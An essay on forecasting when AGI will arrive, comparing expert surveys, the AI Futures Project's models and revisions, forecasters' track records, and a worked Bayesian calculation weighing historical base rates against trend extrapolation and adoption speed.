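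A more likely explanation is that the questions led people to think about different things. People asked about occupations first had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that machines would take over last, while people asked about tasks were given no such list. People's answers also implied later dates when they had to state a probability for a fixed year than when they had to name a year for a fixed probability.

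The task version implies a chance of about 28% by the end of 2036, assuming a straight line between the survey's 10% point in 2027 and its 50% point in 2047. The occupation version implies just under 10%. Citing only one of these figures can make the same researchers look fairly hopeful or very sceptical. The answers are also unstable. In the year after a similar AI Impacts survey in 2022, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier.

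Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone much closer to office work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the last two dates gives about 55% by 2036. He forecasts adoption separately, with a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten. If the time adoption takes doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply only about a one in five chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by the end of 2036.

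### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Most of these forecasts are people's overall judgements. The AI Futures Project also publishes a model, so readers can see which assumptions produce its dates.

Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute such an AI requires and when developers will have it. Until 2026 it relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo assumed a horizon of three years at 80% success, then cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

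In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The second works as follows. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the gain is *u* − 1, because a factor of 1 means no help. Assume that this gain doubles every *d* months. The time until the speed-up reaches the level of an automated coder, *U*, is then

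*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, an adjusted estimate from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date is November 2027. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast by August, near the bottom of the plausible range, the date would be May 2029. Even a large error in the starting figure therefore moves the date by only about a year, as long as the gain keeps doubling.

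Kokotajlo found it striking that all three starting points gave similar dates. This agreement lends the forecasts some support, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs. They also disagreed widely about what the model had left out. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

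### The revision of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's investigation of Anthropic cast doubt on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, because of AI, progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues point out that this effect is far larger than that of making staff 1.7 times as productive. If labour counts for a third of research, as in the earlier calculations, staff would have to become almost five times as productive to match it.

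All the forecasters involved now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that a later and harder milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will be reached before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. AGI as defined here is easier to reach than the second milestone, so the forecasters should consider it at least as likely before 2028.

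They used several methods to date the AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
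| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method is the most interesting and the most fragile. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different assumptions, keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and looks at what happens next in those. In August, such runs were very unlikely according to the model. They may match because their assumptions are right, or because the model has a flaw that happens not to show in these few unusual runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later.

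The result also depends on treating 1.7 as known. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused four fifths of that, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, hardly more than the figure assumed for May, and most of the reason for the revision would disappear. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.6.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects instead that METR did not investigate the step that people who expect AGI late usually consider hard. In that step, an AI that excels at AI research has to produce systems that excel at everything else, for which developers may lack the data. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and still accepts them as evidence about automating AI research. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, since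 METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training runs.

His first point is the stronger one for office work. It counts heavily against a date of 2027 but much less against 2036, because nine more years is a long time to collect the data or find a method that needs less of it.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced a shift of about a year and a half in April, which the last row below applies.

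| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (by December) | 2050 (in July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the move to later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. People still repeat that figure, though it was misleading when published and is now out of date. The AI Futures Project explains that the reports compared the most likely single year in the old forecast with a different kind of number from the new model, and presented Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The most likely year can come well before the median, which is the year when the total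 probability reaches 50%. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030.

In 2025, though, forecasts had moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, they moved their dates earlier again because of METR's evidence on that speedup. Since one hard-to-measure number can shift the date by several years, the forecast is best read as a wide range. The forecasters have always said that they could not name a particular year with confidence.

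### How well earlier forecasts did

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but forecasters have also predicted earlier developments that can be checked. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities in the AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July their preferred estimate was 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

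The predictions varied widely in accuracy around this average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects test scores and data centres, while AI's effect on research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied by pointing to revenue, which had by then overtaken the prediction. After METR's investigation, Lifland and colleagues put the effect on research speed five months ahead of the scenario. Either the effect grew enormously in nine months or the first estimate was far too low.

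Progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurd. But the forecasters graded themselves, and the result is weak evidence about the most important parts of the scenario, which are still to come. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. That may have been an overcorrection, since Benjamin Todd estimated 30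 to 40 hours for the best models in the autumn, which was within her original range.

Her influential 2020 forecast, which was based on estimates of the computing power AGI might need, erred in the same direction. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander, which found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed, mainly from one paper, that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by less than four, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243.

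Expert panels have a similar record on tests of ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since written that its current experts also seem to be substantially underestimating progress. But panels sometimes overestimate it. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual top score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

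Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. But someone can expect both high scores and late AGI if they think the tests measure the wrong things, which Epoch AI gives as a crucial difference between Lifland and the much more sceptical Ege Erdil. Specialists can also misjudge what the tests show. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons were about twenty times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, rather than about four times longer as expected. That error understated AI's abilities, though only at programming.

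Executives, by contrast, have mostly predicted progress too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years, probably in 2025. In spring 2026 the best model measured by METR still failed half of the software tasks that take a person two working days. Amodei was also wrong about the date, but much less wrong about the direction of change. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After fourteen months, it was writing just over 80% of Anthropic's own code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

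Anthropic also told the US government in 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company with making a prediction, but gave it around a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate looks about right, as Anthropic's models were still working mainly as assistants in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI did better with its "research intern" target, which it said it had met on schedule, though by its own measurements.

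### Incentives, private knowledge and shared evidence

AI companies need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and a claim that AGI is two years away helps to persuade them. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Both motives favour early dates, though neither shows that a prediction is false.

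Financial incentives explain Lin's forecast less well, since he wants AI research to slow to about a quarter of its present speed and says people should be angry with him for working on it. Selection may explain more, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to take a job building it or to spend their careers forecasting it. Lifland corrected for this in 2021, when he assumed that people interested in AI safety leaned towards early dates and put his own median at 2060. Correcting for selection was reasonable, but his correction was much too large, and within four years he had moved his median to 2031.

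Company staff also know things that outsiders don't, because they use models months before the public does. Some at Anthropic were claiming large gains when the AI Futures model still gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR found. Their numbers were probably inflated, but they were right that something had changed. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore count company researchers' early dates as modest evidence, and note that many other researchers give later ones. Early access helps most with predicting the next year or two, and gives staff little advantage in judging whether offices will have a system that learns on the job by 2036.

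Forecasters also borrow from one another. Kokotajlo set the doubling time in his August forecast at 5 months instead of about 3.5, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whom he respects, thought growth was slower. *Broad Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term "deference cascades" for cases where each person adjusts towards the others and their agreement can then look like new evidence. The early dates of November 2026 even more clearly share a source, because the AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's investigation, and METR relied on Anthropic's data.

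If someone starts with a 20% chance of AGI by some date, and two forecasters each offer independent evidence that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, the chance rises to 69%. If both forecasters are describing the same report, it rises only to 43%, and hearing from a third or fourth who relies on that report doesn't raise it further. Most of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 rest on METR's trend and the speed-up at Anthropic, so anyone who has already taken those into account would largely be counting the same evidence twice by adding the forecasts.

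## Combining the trends with the historical record

The historical record suggests about a 5% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, but most of the measured trends, if they continue, reach the level of office work years before then. Forecasters usually reconcile the two by judgement. The explicit calculation below also needs judgement, but it shows which steps require it and how much the result depends on it. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

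### Two models and an average

Suppose one of two simple models is right. In the historical model, AI resembles past ambitious research goals, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10%, higher than the 5% prior because that prior was for a harder target. In the trend model, present trends extend to office work, and the chance is 70%. The other 30% allows for a long halt, a shortage of computing power, or a missing ability that takes too long to invent.

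If the historical model starts with a weight of 70% and the trend model with 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 70%, or 28%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists this averaging rule as following directly from the definition of conditional probability. Using only the more likely model's 10% would ignore a 30% chance that the model is wrong. Averaging dates would be no better, because if one model points to 2031 and the other to 2091, the midpoint is 2061, a year that neither model supports.

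A starting estimate of 28% instead of 5% already includes a lot of evidence. If the historical model gave 3%, an overall chance of 5% would imply a weight of only 3% for the trend model. Raising the overall chance to 28% would require evidence about 19 times as likely under the trend model as under the historical one. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, we can treat the 70% and 30% as the weights of an informed person in 2022, who had already seen decades of growth in computing power and the first programs that wrote passable prose and code, and count only later developments as new evidence.

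### Changing the weights

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the weights. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one model divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in the trend model ÷ chance of the evidence in the historical model)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The old odds on the trend model are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the evidence is five times as likely under the trend model, the new odds are 2.14, which gives that model a weight of 68%. The chance of AGI is then 0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 10%, or 51%.

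The last column of the table multiplies the chance of AGI by 40%, which is the chance that AI will do at least half of office work by 2036 ("wide adoption") if AGI arrives by then.

| Likelihood ratio | Weight on the trend model | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of wide adoption by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new evidence) | 30% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 81% | 59% | 23% |

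Evidence that strongly favours one model has a weaker effect on the chance of AGI, because AGI could arrive or fail to arrive under either model. Evidence that favours the trend model by a ratio of 5 favours AGI arriving by 2036 over not arriving by a ratio of only 2.7. However strong the evidence for the trend model, it can't raise the chance of AGI by 2036 above 70%. Going higher requires evidence about where the trends lead, such as a trial in which a system does an accounts job competently for six months.

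The 40% has to be an average over arrival dates, since a system that arrives in 2028 has eight years to spread and one that arrives in 2035 has hardly any. It is probably somewhat high, given the adoption rates described earlier, though Scott Alexander's forecasts imply a similar figure.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the fivefold case.

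| Input (value in the fivefold case) | Range tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of wide adoption by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight on the trend model (30%) | 10% to 50% | 31% to 60% | 13% to 24% |
| Chance of AGI in the trend model (70%) | 50% to 90% | 37% to 65% | 15% to 26% |
| Likelihood ratio (5) | 2 to 10 | 38% to 59% | 15% to 23% |
| Chance of AGI in the historical model (10%) | 5% to 20% | 49% to 54% | 20% to 22% |
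| Chance of wide adoption if AGI arrives (40%) | 20% to 60% | 51% | 10% to 31% |

Doubling the base rate from 10% to 20% adds only three percentage points to the forecast, so whether history implies 5% or 10% matters little. History affects the forecast mainly through the weight given to the historical model. The forecast for wide adoption depends most on the speed of adoption.

The most serious weakness of the calculation, which the second row doesn't show, is that trends could continue on tests without carrying over to office work. Suppose we split the trend model's 30% equally between the original version and a "tests only" version in which the chance of AGI is 25%. High test scores are equally likely in both versions, so more results of the same kind can't show which is right. A fivefold ratio raises both weights equally, and the chance of AGI comes out at 36% instead of 51%.

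### What a believer in gradual change would have expected

A likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the evidence would be under each model, not on how impressive it is. Someone who held the historical model in 2022 could have expected AI to improve a great deal in four years and still need another forty to do most office work.

Few people wrote down what they expected, but the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned in the previous section gives some idea. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) had assigned to four results that later happened.

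| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If the superforecasters roughly represent the historical model and the experts the trend model, the ratio is about 2.5. The experts represent the trend model imperfectly, since they also thought these results unlikely. A firmer believer in the trends might have given the results an average probability of 50%, which would raise the ratio to about 5.

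A later comparison, Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of 421 people, found that those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later. The results were therefore hardly evidence for either group's view over the other's. But 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the two groups' expectations differed only slightly. The survey can't show how surprised a real sceptic would have been.

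### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying the four ratios in the table would be a mistake, because the results aren't independent. The product is 65, which would raise the chance of AGI to 68%. The ratio for the second result should compare how likely that result was in each model once the first was known. After language models had done far better than expected at competition problems, even a sceptic would not have been much surprised by a high score on multiple-choice exams. If all four results count as one surprise with a ratio of 2.5, the chance of AGI is 41%.

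*AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, reports that an earlier group of forecasters had also done poorly, with the real scores at the far upper end of what they thought possible, and that its own author had made the same error. This confirms that the progress surprised many people, but it is hardly a second reason to favour the trend model.

Benchmark scores rise together because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 versions of AI models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, including GDPval. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the general factor behind the scores closely followed the models' release dates. When Zhu hid the scores on one of the four benchmarks closest to paid work, the average of the other eleven predicted about 77% of the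 variation in the hidden scores. Using a more detailed description of each model raised this only to 81%.

The average correlation between pairs of Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79. If *n* measurements all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, or about 1.2 in this case. The formula is only a rough guide, because it concerns differences between models, not the future of AI, but it shows that a twelfth rising score can add little evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. It used data from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two studies are not independent.

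The correlation supports the trend model in one way. Scores on work-like tests have risen along with scores in mathematics and science, so progress hasn't been limited to a few academic subjects. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second pattern, in which models were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The most informative new results concern abilities that a model's general score predicts poorly, which may include learning on the job.

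The table below combines several developments since 2022. The first row uses the tournament's averages, rounded, and the other probabilities are invented. Each probability assumes knowledge of the rows above it.

| Development | Chance in the historical model | Chance in the trend model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores far above most forecasts | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Scores on office tasks rise quickly too | 70% | 85% | 1.2 |
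| AI noticeably speeds up AI research | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Agents still learn little on the job | 90% | 65% | 0.7 |
| About a quarter of American firms use AI | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Together these ratios come to about 3.5, which gives a 46% chance of AGI. Without the third row, which rests largely on data that outsiders can't check, the chance is 39%. A reader who thinks the lack of learning on the job is much stronger evidence against AGI could set its ratio at 0.3, which would lower the 46% to about 33%.

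Bayes' rule doesn't settle disagreements like this one, because no experiment has fixed the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be under each view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with different starting beliefs can agree about likelihoods when an experiment fixes them objectively, as in a medical test with a known error rate.

### The argument over the outside view

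The starting weight on the historical model matters as much as anything in the calculation, and the best-known argument for making it large comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts how, after a year, the members privately estimated that they needed about two more. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had already known this when he gave his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish.

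Kahneman distinguishes the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a project, from the outside view, a forecast based on the results of similar projects. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to see their own problem as unique and ignore past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. That description fits AI developers who argue that this time is different well.

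But Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point to be adjusted for the facts of the case, as in Bayes' rule. He also says the method works only if the reference class is "properly chosen". The curriculum expert knew of several teams that had attempted the same task and reached the same stage, but nobody has a comparable list of cases for AGI.

Yudkowsky has proposed that a comparison is only an analogy, not a reference class, if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. By this test, Davidson's mathematical conjectures are an analogy, since they resemble one another far more than they resemble AGI. His class of ambitious technologies does better, but partly because its members have so little in common. Critics reply that reference classes and analogies differ only in degree, because even predicting next year's habits from the last ten years requires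 assuming that next year will be similar.

Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" itself. He found people using it for reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, trust in experts, and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Kahneman's evidence supports the first of these, and the others gain credibility by sharing its name. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using.

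His objection is sound, regardless of his forecasts. Someone who extends METR's trend line and someone who counts seventy years without AGI can both claim to take the outside view, yet they support opposite models in the calculation. A defender of the term suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would fix most of the problem.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends. This favours extrapolation, although the program did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost about twice what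 they had predicted. So the historical pattern of technologies arriving later than predicted still held for those that need new industrial plants, while AI advanced faster than predicted. It may therefore be better to use software as the reference class for AI's abilities, and industrial plants as the reference class for its data centres.

Relying on experts avoids the need to choose a method, but choosing which experts to trust raises similar problems. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave AGI, under a demanding definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, or about 20% overall. The panel's experts also predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the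 year left.

That is a reason to adjust the panel's dates, but not to ignore them. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record doesn't clearly identify better long-term forecasters either. The panel members had already seen both the history and the trends, so their forecast is best used as a check on the calculation.

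### What slow adoption says about capability

The three senses of gradual change from the opening section affect different parts of the calculation. The claim that ambitious technologies seldom arrive in a given decade affects the starting weights and the historical model's 10%. The claim that capabilities improve smoothly changes nothing by itself, because progress could be smooth in either model. The third claim, that economies absorb inventions slowly, affects the chance of wide adoption after AGI. The slow spread of electric motors and the survey data on American firms bear on this claim.

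Someone who is certain that offices change slowly might cut the chance that a capable system is widely adopted from 40% to 10%. In the fivefold case, this lowers the overall chance of wide adoption by 2036 from 20% to 5%, but the chance that a capable system exists stays at 51%.

If we strongly expect firms to adopt AI slowly, weak economic data is less useful as evidence that AI can't do the work. Suppose we learned only that AI was not doing half of office work at the end of 2036. If AGI, once it existed, had a 90% chance of being widely adopted by then, this news would lower the chance that AGI existed from 51% to 9%. If wide adoption had only a 10% chance, the news would lower it to just 48%, because we would have expected little adoption either way. A sceptic therefore can't argue both that firms take decades to adopt a technology and that today's modest productivity figures show AI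 can't do the work.

Slow adoption could reduce developers' revenue and so slow the growth of AI capability. The trend model's 70% estimate should account for this effect. If the effect lowered that estimate to 60%, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 51% to 44%.
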